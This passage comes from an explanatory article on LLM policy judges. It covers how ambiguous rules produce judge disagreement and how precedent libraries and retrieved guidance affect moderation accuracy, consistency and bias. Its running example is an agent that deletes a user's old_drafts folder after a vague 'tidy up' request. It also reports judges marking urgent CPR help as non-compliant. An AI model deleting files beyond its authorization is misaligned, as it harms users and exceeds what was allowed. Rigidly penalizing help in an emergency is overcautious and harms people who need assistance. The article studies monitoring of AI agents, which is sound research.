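The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which a model proposed ten rewrites at a time and they kept the one with the lowest entropy. Only one of the five final rules passed the human check. The rule on long-term risks to humanity had become a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches good behavior. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Similarly, if an operator replaced the file policy with a ban on deleting files whose names contain "final", judges would agree almost perfectly, but most users' files would be unprotected.

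### Can judges agree too much?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise. They argue that when models disagree about what serves humanity's benefit in more than 85% of conversations, the rule has left the judge to choose among moral positions that reasonable people hold. Even if every model agreed, they would still be choosing a moral position, but nobody would notice. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model picking one of several legitimate meanings and bypassing the debate people would normally have about it.

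An example from SpecEval shows how agreement between judges can hide a problem. A user whose friend was unconscious beside a pool asked for detailed CPR instructions while waiting for an ambulance. Three models gave them, and all three judges marked all three responses as non-compliant because the relevant statement in the Model Spec calls for generic advice and a disclaimer. The same statement also calls for models to try to prevent imminent harm, and Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed its wording at the expense of its purpose. The entropy of the judges' verdicts was zero, so the researchers found the problem only by reading the responses and the judges' explanations.

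The objection is less convincing when applied to He and colleagues' figures. Most everyday conversations with a chatbot have little bearing on humanity as a whole. If models disagree about whether help with a spreadsheet shows "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the rule doesn't fit the case, and the disagreement probably doesn't reflect different moral positions. Rewriting the rule would not suppress a legitimate debate.

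Who has a stake in the answer also matters. The operator of the file policy can choose a meaning of "authorization" and tell users about it, and most users would be better off with a clear rule. On a public platform, a definition of hate speech affects people who disagree deeply about it and had no part in writing the policy. But inconsistent verdicts don't accommodate that disagreement. A judge that removes one post and keeps an equivalent one treats the two users differently for no defensible reason. The people affected need a decision from someone who has to explain it and can change it.

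### Escalating the case or amending the rule

Disagreement can help identify the cases that people should decide. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system, presented by the content policy specialist Dave Willner, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the policy's writers, who can then clarify the text.

Paraphrases may not reveal every ambiguity, though. In tests by Weng and colleagues, equivalent rewrites had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol, but a judge like this could apply the same meaning of "authorization" under every paraphrase. It is probably better to write out the competing readings and run the judge several times under each. For the file policy, one version would define authorization as naming the files, and the other would include anything the request reasonably implies.

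| Verdicts within each reading | Verdicts across readings | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Same | The ambiguity doesn't affect this case | Keep the verdict, with occasional human checks |
| Stable | Different | The policy supports both verdicts | Send the case to the policy's authors |
| Unstable | Same or different | Random variation or a vague boundary | Take a majority vote or ask a person |

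If the two readings lead to different verdicts in 12 of 200 cases, the policy's authors can discuss those 12, and their decision on "authorization" may settle them all. The occasional checks are still necessary because a judge can make the same mistake under both readings, as the CPR example suggests.

The policy's authors could then amend it, for example to say that a request to tidy up does not authorize deletion unless the user names the files. This would make the old_drafts deletion a violation, but also the Downloads deletion, where the agent removed only temporary files it had created. Testing the amended policy on past cases would reveal this side effect, and the authors could add an exception for files the agent created. They could also leave the rule general and attach decided cases to show how it applies, which is closer to how courts handle vague rules.

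A judge that has to approve an agent's action within seconds can't wait for the policy's authors to clarify it. Instead, it can block the deletion and have the agent ask the user whether to delete old_drafts. If the user says yes, the deletion is authorized under either reading.

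## Do past decisions make new verdicts more reliable?

Once the policy's authors decide the old_drafts case, they can record the decision instead of rewriting the rule. The judge would then receive earlier cases and their verdicts along with the policy. This could make the judge more accurate, meaning its verdicts match the authors' decisions more often. It could also make the judge more consistent when the same case or a similar one comes up later. Researchers have tested accuracy far more than consistency.

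### The argument for precedent

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge. A judge starts with the rules in a statute and then looks at how earlier courts applied them. Each case shows what a rule means for one set of facts, so the rule becomes more specific as cases accumulate, and nobody has to foresee every situation. Earlier decisions also limit the judge, who must sometimes follow one they disagree with. If the cases support more than one outcome, the judge chooses based on justice, policy or principle, and gives reasons that later judges can use.

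A ruling under the file policy could state that "tidy up" did not authorize deleting old_drafts and leave open what "free up some disk space" authorizes until that case arises.

Caputo also likens a model's training data to precedent, but the comparison is loose. Unlike a stored case base, training data mostly doesn't record decisions made under the operator's policy. An operator also can't look up the training item that led to a verdict and overrule it, as they could with a stored case.

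In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose reasoning from precedent in situations that neither the law nor a safety specification fully covers. They add that AI systems can't yet make the complex value judgments this requires. Their wider argument for borrowing from law relies mainly on law's legitimacy, since democratic institutions make it in public and are accountable for it. A company's log of moderation decisions lacks that legitimacy, so the argument for using one has to be practical.

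### Case Law Grounding: retrieve, select, decide

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a method with three steps, which either a person or a language model can carry out:

1. **Retrieve.** Software turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** The decision-maker marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applying, which amounts to distinguishing it. The language model handled each past case in a separate request that included the earlier decision.
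3. **Decide.** Software adopts the most common decision among the selected cases. If there is a tie, or if nothing was selected, the closest case decides.

Suppose the library contains the Downloads case (compliant) and the Reports case (violation), and old_drafts is the new case. The verdict is "violation" if the model selects only Reports and "compliant" if it selects only Downloads. The hard judgment has moved to the second step, where the model selects cases. Because it can see each past decision, it can select the ones that support the verdict it already prefers. Chen and Zhang come close to encouraging this by defining precedents as cases on the same side of the decision boundary as the new one.

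The researchers tested the method on five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove a comment as the community's moderators had done. For the other two, the task was to match the group's average toxicity ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Both of these groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been the target of them. For comparison, other participants and the same model decided cases using written guidelines instead. The model was GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-turbo-preview), with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large for retrieval, so the results predate several generations of models.

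The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy past cases added compared with written guidelines.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts, also a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |

Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient even toward doubtful comments, which leaves less ambiguity for precedents to resolve.

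The gains are large, but they may be partly due to incomplete written guidelines. Moderators often apply norms that a community never writes down, and past decisions reveal those norms, so a more detailed policy might have closed some of the gap. Some samples were also tiny, such as the one batch of ten comments used for the human result on r/Coronavirus.

### Binding and advisory precedents

Courts distinguish between precedents a judge must follow and those a judge only has to consider. Chen and Zhang compared the two using the same people and cases. After selecting precedents, each participant also gave their own final decision, which could depart from those precedents.

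In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the written guidelines. People apparently recognized which past cases were relevant but then relied on their own opinions. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with the guidelines, while binding ones were not significantly more accurate.

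This is suggestive evidence for binding precedents, but the researchers compared each version only with the guidelines, not with the other version. Even if only one version is significantly better than the guidelines, the two may not differ significantly from each other. The researchers also didn't test advisory precedents on the language model, because they couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt. An operator who pastes a few decided cases into a judge's prompt is using advisory precedents, so the gains in the table may not apply.

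### CaseLaw: precedents that vote

Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, has built CaseLaw, a system in which past decisions fully determine new verdicts (Lu, Li and colleagues, *Case as Judge*, November 2026). A language model summarizes each post, but no model decides whether the post breaks the policy.

The summarizing model, NoteCap, was trained on 100,000 annotated posts. It processes a post's text, images, video and speech and fills in a fixed form with the main claim, topic, subtopic, type of expression, and six to eight suspicious passages copied word for word. An embedding model turns the form into numbers, and software uses them to find the 16 most similar precedents in a library of 40,000.

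Each precedent $i$ has its own similarity threshold $\tau_i$, and it votes only if its similarity to the new post, $s_i$, reaches that threshold. The number of votes for a label $\ell$ is

$$n_\ell = \left|\{\, i \in N : s_i \ge \tau_i \ \text{ and } \ y_i = \ell \,\}\right|$$

where $N$ is the set of 16 retrieved precedents and $y_i$ is the label of precedent $i$. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no precedent reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person. The team sets each threshold using posts with known labels, balancing missed violations against false alarms. Precedents in which the risk is only implied get higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts.

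Here is how the vote might go for old_drafts, with invented numbers and three precedents:

| Precedent | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Violation | 0.86 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Precedent A | Violation | 0.84 | 0.90 | No |
| Downloads | Compliant | 0.82 | 0.75 | Yes |

The vote is tied one to one, and Reports is closer, so the verdict is "violation". If the summary had left out that the user was editing a draft that morning, the similarity to Downloads might have risen to 0.87 and reversed the verdict. Everything after the summary is a fixed calculation, so the system's consistency depends largely on the summaries.

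### Changing the policy by relabeling cases

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 professional moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They then added four exemptions to the policy, including one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalize to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. Moderators update CaseLaw by searching for the precedents that a new rule affects and relabeling them, without retraining a model or editing a prompt.

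The table gives each system's recall (the share of posts at a given risk level that it labeled correctly), averaged over the four levels. Precision followed the same pattern.

| System | How it decides | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Precedents vote | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | A fine-tuned model sees the policy and retrieved examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning | A model trained on labeled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
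| Fixed few-shot | A model sees examples with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | A general safety model | 58.8% | 50.1% |
| Zero-shot | A model sees only the policy | 49.8% | 46.1% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell about as much as it would have if its verdicts had stayed the same. A judge that was right on 77% of posts before 20% of the labels changed would still be right on about 61%, plus the few posts where the new label happened to match its old error. CaseLaw had the corrected labels in its library, and a fine-tuned model retrained on the same labels might have recovered most of its loss, although retraining would have taken longer and cost more.

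The results are therefore good evidence that relabeling precedents updates a judge effectively, but weaker evidence that precedents work better than a written policy. The model given only the policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and a stronger one might have applied the exemptions much better. CaseLaw also led on a public set of prompts in five safety categories, with an average recall of 89.9% compared with 84.8% for Class-RAG, but that test had no policy change.

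### What the library has to contain

The team also varied parts of the system and found that the summaries made a large difference. On 2,000 posts sorted into safe and unsafe, recall was 65–69% when the system compared the raw posts, 73–75% with ordinary summaries and 85–88% with NoteCap's forms. Increasing the number of retrieved precedents from 4 to 16 also helped, but going from 16 to 24 changed the results by no more than two points.

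The next table shows how the library affected the average F1 score across the four risk levels.

| Library | F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 distinct cases, equal numbers per label | 83.8% |
| 20,000 cases | 78.4% |
| 5,000 cases | 72.3% |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0% |
| 40,000 cases, most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3% |
| 40,000 cases, 75% of them near-duplicates | 69.5% |

Few operators have 40,000 reliably labeled cases. Bench-Capon estimated that fewer than 150 precedents could settle a whole area of trade secret law, but this assumed that people had already broken each case into issues and factors. A system that compares whole cases by similarity needs many more precedents, because it needs a similar one for every new case.

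The library in the last row did worse than a library of only 5,000 cases, even though it still contained 17,240 distinct groups of cases. The duplicates must have done harm, probably by outvoting more relevant precedents. An operator who adds every verdict to the library would create this problem, especially if most cases are routine.

### Examples against written instructions

Past decisions worked no better than a detailed written policy in a test on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared two ways of guiding the same models. One gave them Bluesky's label definitions, principles and detailed rules, about 3,000 words in all. The other gave them the same definitions and past decisions, ten for each of nine kinds of violation and ten on safe posts.

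On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the examples. GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.41 and 0.42, and the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Only about two dozen of these posts were violations, so the 0.01 differences for Gemini and GPT-5.6-terra are too small to distinguish from chance. Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the full policy for Gemini and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6-terra, mainly because many of the examples contained images.

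These scores are for "prototypical" examples, the most typical posts for each label. The past posts most similar to the new one did worse as examples, even though the other systems choose precedents by similarity. Across ten models, the share of safe posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with the most similar ones. The label "rude" accounted for much of the increase. Gemini was an exception and flagged less than 6% of random posts with any kind of example.

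The choice of examples probably explains this. For each new post, the models received up to 90 similar violations, plus ten safe posts from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. A mildly crude joke would appear next to ten rude posts and no crude jokes that a moderator had allowed. In HYPO's terms, the judge had one side's precedents and almost no counterexamples. A library for the file policy would have the same flaw if the operator stored only violations.

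Majumdar and colleagues also scored the models against the researchers' own labels, while the examples came from Bluesky's moderators. When the researchers reviewed a sample of posts that Bluesky had labeled as violations, they agreed with only 83.7% of the labels. In Chen and Zhang's study and the CaseLaw study, the precedents and the correct answers came from the same source. Precedents show a judge how particular people decide, so they should help most when the operator wants decisions like theirs. This may explain much of the difference between the studies, although nobody has tested it directly.

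### Retrieved guidance in a live system

A library can also store lessons from past cases instead of the cases themselves. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies a moderation system at the Chinese company Qiyuan Tech that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. The company extracted 105,000 short pieces of guidance from about 300,000 labeled examples. Each piece describes when it applies, a common mistake and the correct decision, much like the one-paragraph summaries that lawyers use to find cases. The guidance is advisory, because the model is told to ignore any that doesn't fit.

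The test set contained 1,500 messages. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the whole path through a category tree up to three levels deep. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Guidance in the prompt | Correct category | Violations missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Ten random items | 57.0% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| One short summary for all messages | 69.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
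| Ten items retrieved for each message | 82.1% | 1.2% | 7.1% |

Random guidance added about 10 points, so finding relevant items accounts for only part of the 35-point gain. Retrieval also raised the scores of three newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 67.6% to 90.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash and GLM-5.3-flash reached about 86%.

Retrieval helped much less when a policy judge only had to decide whether a message was a violation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, with violations and harmless messages weighted equally, was 94.7% without guidance and 95.9% with retrieval. Most of the 35-point gain came from choosing the right category for messages the model already flagged as violations.

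Retrieval also led to some over-enforcement. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are violations. Compared with the short summary, retrieval would catch about four more of them and wrongly flag about 190 more harmless messages. In one example from Sun and Zhang, someone wrote about crying at their desk without anyone noticing. Without guidance, the model treated this as ordinary sadness. When retrieval added guidance on mental health risks that mentioned loneliness, the model flagged the message. The guidance was close enough to seem relevant but didn't state when it should not apply. The next section covers wrong and misleading precedents.

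### Were the verdicts more consistent?

All four experiments measured accuracy, but none measured how often the final verdict on a single case changed between runs or whether similar cases got the same verdict.

| Study | Agreement with labels | Same case repeated | Similar cases compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | Yes | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Retrieved precedents and overall scores, over five runs | No |
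| Majumdar and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Sun and Zhang | Yes | Overall accuracy only, over three runs | No |

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing whether the same post gets the same verdict every time. They summarized 5,000 posts five times each and checked whether the five most similar precedents stayed the same. When NoteCap wrote the summaries, the precedents never changed. Since CaseLaw's vote is a fixed calculation, it would presumably return the same verdict every time with NoteCap. With summaries by GPT-6.1-sol, the steadiest of the three general-purpose models tested, the precedents changed at least once for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. A change in precedents doesn't always change the verdict, because the new precedents may have the same labels.

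Results this stable can still be inaccurate. When the team compared raw posts instead of summaries, the results were equally stable over five runs, but the system got about a third of the posts wrong.

Sun and Zhang found that accuracy with retrieval varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over three runs. Individual verdicts may still have changed between runs, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Majumdar and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero without repeating any case. They found that Gemma 4 gave the same label with the full policy as with typical examples on 82.4% of posts that Bluesky had already moderated. On 27 posts, the verdict changed from "safe" with the policy to a violation with the examples, and human labels supported "safe" on 22 of them. These figures measure how much verdicts change when an operator switches methods, not how consistent either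 method is.

Chen and Zhang argue that a shared set of precedents should make different decision-makers more consistent. This is plausible, since two near-identical cases will usually retrieve the same precedents, but it isn't guaranteed. A small difference between the cases can move a precedent across its threshold, and the model that selects precedents can make different selections from run to run. Majority votes among similar cases don't enforce the a fortiori constraint either, because several "compliant" precedents can outvote a "violation" precedent that should have decided the case.

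Precedents could make a judge too consistent. Two records that differ only in whether the user wrote "check with me before you delete anything" would probably retrieve the same precedents and get the same verdict, although they should get different ones. An operator could test for this by running the judge with and without precedents on pairs like these, on exact copies, and on pairs that differ only in a folder's name.

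### From posts to agents' actions

These results come mostly from social media, apart from one test on prompts for image generators and another on messages sent to a language model. An embedding of an agent's whole log would mostly reflect the type of task and the commands the agent ran, rather than the one sentence from the user that may decide the case. For example, two logs of an agent cleaning up a project folder would have similar embeddings whatever the user had permitted.

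Sun and Zhang also tested retrieved guidance on a task closer to what agents do, choosing the right tool for a user's request. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 89.0%. But selecting a tool is different from judging whether the user authorized its use, so this is only weak evidence about monitoring.

The method for updating a judge should transfer more easily. If the people who write the file policy decide that a request to tidy up doesn't authorize deletion, they can find and relabel the affected cases, whether they are posts or logs. The summaries would need to change, because NoteCap's form has no field for permission. A form for agent logs would have to record what the user permitted, which files the agent deleted and whether the user could recover them.

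The library would also need protection against near-copies. If the operator stored each of a denied agent's retries as a separate precedent, one dispute could dominate later votes.

CaseLaw passes a post to a person when no precedent is close enough. This would suit agents well, because the user is often available to ask. The user's answer about old_drafts could then become a new precedent, but it would apply only to that user unless the policy's authors decided to extend it to everyone.

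## How can past decisions mislead a judge?

A stored precedent can mislead a judge through its facts or its recorded verdict. The verdict may be wrong, and even accurate facts can make a new case look better or worse than it is. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the facts and the verdict separately to find out how much each affects a judge.

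### A complaint about hot water

The team paraphrased nine public policies, such as Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests for refunds and similar decisions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times, given only the policy. The 65 requests that it approved in some runs and denied in others became the test cases.

For each of these close calls, the researchers wrote six versions with a few details changed. Three were strong requests that the policy clearly supports, and three were weak ones that it clearly doesn't. The model then decided the original request again with either the strong or the weak versions as precedents. The three precedents were all labeled APPROVE, all labeled DENY or all unlabeled.

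In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. In the near-copies with a weak case for a refund, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests used up the hot water themselves, or they complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. In those with a strong case, the host canceled the day before the stay, there was no hot water throughout a winter stay, or there was no running water at all.

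| Precedents | Label | Times approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 of 6 |
| Weak | DENY | 0 of 6 |
| Weak | APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| Weak | None | 6 of 6 |
| Strong | None | 0 of 6 |

Changing the labels on the weak precedents reversed every verdict. Removing the labels and changing the facts also reversed every verdict, but in a less obvious direction. When the precedents involved guests with no water at all, DeepSeek called having only ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience. When they involved a crooked shower head, it called the same problem an amenity that didn't work.

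### Wrong labels have the most force

The next table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without precedents, it approved 51.5%.

| Label on the precedents | Weak precedents | Strong precedents |
|---|---|---|
| DENY | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| None | 58.5% | 34.6% |
| APPROVE | 76.7% | 40.0% |

Switching the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 33.6 points with strong precedents and 44.6 with weak ones, or 39.1 on average. Yao and colleagues call this the label effect, and it was positive under all nine policies.

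A court might behave in a similar way. If a company refunded a guest for a crooked shower head, the a fortiori constraint requires it to refund one whose hot water runs out. If it refused a guest who had no water at all, it must refuse this one too. When the labels are right, the judge can distinguish the precedents and decide either way. A judge that followed the constraint perfectly would therefore always approve next to weak precedents labeled APPROVE, never approve next to strong ones labeled DENY, and otherwise approve at its usual rate. Its label effect would be about 50 points. (This is only approximate, because some of the strong near-copies qualify under a different part of the policy.)

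A large label effect is therefore not a reasoning error in itself, but it is dangerous when the case base contains mistakes, because the mislabeled precedents are often the ones that settle new cases. DeepSeek also went further than the constraint requires. Correct DENY labels on weak precedents cut its approval rate from 58.5% to 32.1%, although denying a refund for a crooked shower head doesn't oblige a judge to deny one for failing hot water.

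The researchers repeated the test with six Claude and GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that differ from the request only on the disputed point, such as how badly the hot water failed. The facts effect in the table is the change in approval when unlabeled strong precedents replace unlabeled weak ones. All figures are in percentage points, and those in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

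| Model | Label effect | Label effect, disputed point only | Facts effect | Facts effect, disputed point only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
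| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. The labels had no clear effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from the labels with one set of near-copies.

The facts changed the larger models' verdicts by 13 to 41 points, so those verdicts were not fixed. This makes it less likely that the larger models ignored the labels only because they found the requests easy, although the requests were close calls for DeepSeek. An average effect near zero can also hide changes in both directions. With the second set of near-copies, APPROVE labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20, although some of that is noise because each condition had only three runs.

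### Telling the judge to ignore the labels

Prompt instructions reduce the label effect but don't eliminate it. In a separate run, DeepSeek's label effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 when the prompt warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the verdict should follow the written criteria. It fell to 29.1 when the prompt told the model not to rely on recorded decisions at all. Reasoning before the verdict also reduced the effect, from 55.1 points to 37.5 on a set of fictional policies.

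In practice, software would choose the precedents. Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to retrieve the three most similar to each request. When they reversed every stored label, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points toward the wrong labels. It still moved 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request being judged. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

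The effect of a precedent's label depends heavily on how similar the precedent is to the case being judged. When the precedents were near-copies of a randomly chosen request under the same policy, DeepSeek's label effect was only 6.3 points and could have been chance. A mislabeled precedent therefore mostly harms judgments of cases that closely resemble it, and a good search is designed to retrieve it for those cases.

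### Distinguishing or contrast?

The facts effect is harder to explain, but Yao and colleagues offer two possibilities. The model may use the strong precedents to identify what the new request lacks, whether or not the policy makes that difference decisive. Or the strong precedents may raise the standard, so that an ordinary request looks weak beside them.

Working out what a case lacks resembles distinguishing it from a precedent, which frees a judge from following the precedent but gives no reason to decide the other way. A judge that distinguishes the case of the guest with no running water should therefore return to its starting approval rate, about 51.5% for DeepSeek, rather than fall to 34.6%. The unlabeled precedents also had no recorded outcome to distinguish.

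Because "minor" is a vague word, a judge could reasonably learn what counts as minor from the range of complaints a company receives. But the three cases that a search returns are not a fair sample of that range, and the policy's meaning shouldn't depend on them.

Existing evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Precedents taken from another request still produced a facts effect of −16.7 points in DeepSeek. This favors the explanation that precedents raise the bar, since precedents from another request are less suited to showing what this one lacks. But Opus and Sol reacted more strongly when the near-copies differed only on the disputed point, as expected if they were looking for the missing fact. DeepSeek's facts effect was about −25 points both for requests that people would approve and for those they would deny.

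Other studies have found contrast effects. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four older models rate how relevant documents were to a search. The models mostly scored the same document lower when it came after highly relevant ones. Human judges may do something similar. *Relative Judgments* (Leibovitch, 2016) found that judges treat a case more severely when the rest of their caseload is milder. But *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) found the opposite in Cook County, Illinois, where judges gave 13% longer sentences in the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The murder could make the next crime look mild, while its long sentence could lead the judge to give a longer one next time. Researchers using court records can't vary the crime and the sentence separately to test this.

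With a policy judge, an operator can. Suppose the file policy makes authorization the only thing that matters, and the new case is old_drafts, which the agent deleted after a request to tidy up. The operator could run the judge with each of these unlabeled precedents:

| Unlabeled precedent | What differs from old_drafts | If the judge looks for relevant differences | If the judge reacts to contrast |
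|---|---|---|---|
| After the same request, the agent deleted 10,000 files | Only the scale | No change | More "compliant" verdicts |
| The user named the folder to delete, and the agent deleted it | Only the permission | More "violation" verdicts | More "violation" verdicts |

The precedent with 10,000 files is the useful one, because contrast should be the only thing that changes the verdict. The other precedent is a check that the judge notices differences in permission. The operator should also repeat the test on cases that the policy clearly settles, because any shift there is a mistake, whatever causes it.

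### When correct precedents make a judge worse

Three people who hadn't helped write the requests judged 40 of them from the policy alone and agreed on an answer for each. Without precedents, GPT-6.1 Sol matched their answers in 94.9% of its decisions. When Yao and colleagues gave the models retrieved precedents with correct labels, agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 19.7 for Opus.

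Reversing all the labels then raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points, barely changed Sol's, and lowered DeepSeek's by 23.9 points. Correcting the labels in a case base would therefore have helped DeepSeek but not the two stronger models, because the facts of the precedents probably misled them.

Precedents improved accuracy in the previous section, where they reflected moderators' unwritten norms. Here the human answers came from the written policy, so precedents had little to add. The requests were also deliberately hard, and the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40. Opus and Sol might lose much less accuracy on ordinary cases. An operator with a strong judge and a detailed policy should still check that precedents help before adding them.

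### Earlier verdicts on the same case

A judge may also see an earlier verdict on the very case it is deciding, for example when a user appeals or an agent resubmits a command. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with eight models and 20 texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, sometimes after reading that it was a revision with an earlier score below the pass mark of 4. The earlier scores were random, but seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

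The team then had GPT-4.1 check marketing messages for compliance, using human labels as the correct answers. On messages that an older classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. On messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the team showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%).

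A warning to disregard the earlier result prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but it didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a text from 0 to 5. Hiding the earlier result from whoever reviews the appeal is safer than asking them to ignore it.

Verdicts on unrelated cases can matter too if the judge handles many cases in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals, with each item shown either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. A model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of these changes must be noise, because each usual answer was the majority of only ten runs at a temperature of 1.0. The average shift was about twice as large on items where the model had been unsure.

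The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit concludes that earlier verdicts push a judge toward "no", but under the paper's own formula, the same figures mean that "yes" became more common. In a separate test of two models on code, "yes" also became more likely after either kind of history. Whichever way the shift goes, the remedy is to start a new conversation for each case.

### Maintaining a case base

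A real case base would have fewer errors than one with every label reversed. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested smaller shares of wrong labels on typed decision models, which return a probability for each option. When 30% of the stored examples had plausible but wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for a model called Jev and by an average of 12.6 points for six others. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, examples still improved Jev's accuracy by 8.1 points.

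Errors did more harm when they all favored the same wrong option than when they were spread over several. A policy judge usually has only two verdicts, so all its labeling errors on similar cases give the same wrong verdict.

Checking labels at random is inefficient. When Bodner corrected the errors in 10% of the examples, Jev regained only about one point. An operator could start with the precedents that the search retrieves most often, and with pairs that violate the a fortiori constraint, where at least one label is probably wrong. If nobody can tell which, it is better to remove both for now. Jev lost 13.1 fewer points when examples were left out than when they were kept with wrong labels.

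A judge's own verdicts should be checked before they enter the case base. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store their past work and consult it on later tasks, mostly using the older GPT-4o mini. An agent that answered questions about medical records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 examples, and 13.0% when it stored everything it did, including mistakes that became examples for later tasks. When it stored only work that matched the correct answer, it was right 38.9% of the time.

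Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to bad results raised this to 42.7%, but only because the researchers could reliably identify bad results. In another agent, which detected network attacks, deleting examples based on a language model's opinion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. For a policy judge, the equivalent reliable check is review by a person who knows the policy.

The operator also has to update the precedents whenever the policy changes. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of two categories, such as assassination and terrorism, and had models classify news reports by the new definitions. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score on reports of political violence was 0.39 when the examples it was given kept their old labels, and 0.79 when the researchers relabeled them to match. Swapping definitions is a harsher test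 than a normal amendment, because it gives familiar words the wrong meaning. But the result suggests that if the operator amends the file policy so that "tidy up" no longer authorizes deletion, and leaves old "compliant" verdicts in the case base, the judge may go on applying the old rule.

Finally, a new model needs new tests, even if it comes from the same family. Jev's next version lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than its predecessor. An operator can run the judge on a few dozen close calls without precedents, with precedents as stored, with the labels reversed and with the labels removed. When the near-copies differed only on the disputed point, the facts effect was 13 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 41 for Opus 5.5, yet an operator who moved from Haiku to Opus and tested only reversed labels would probably conclude that the problem had gone away.

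## Would an explicit structure of factors make verdicts more reliable?

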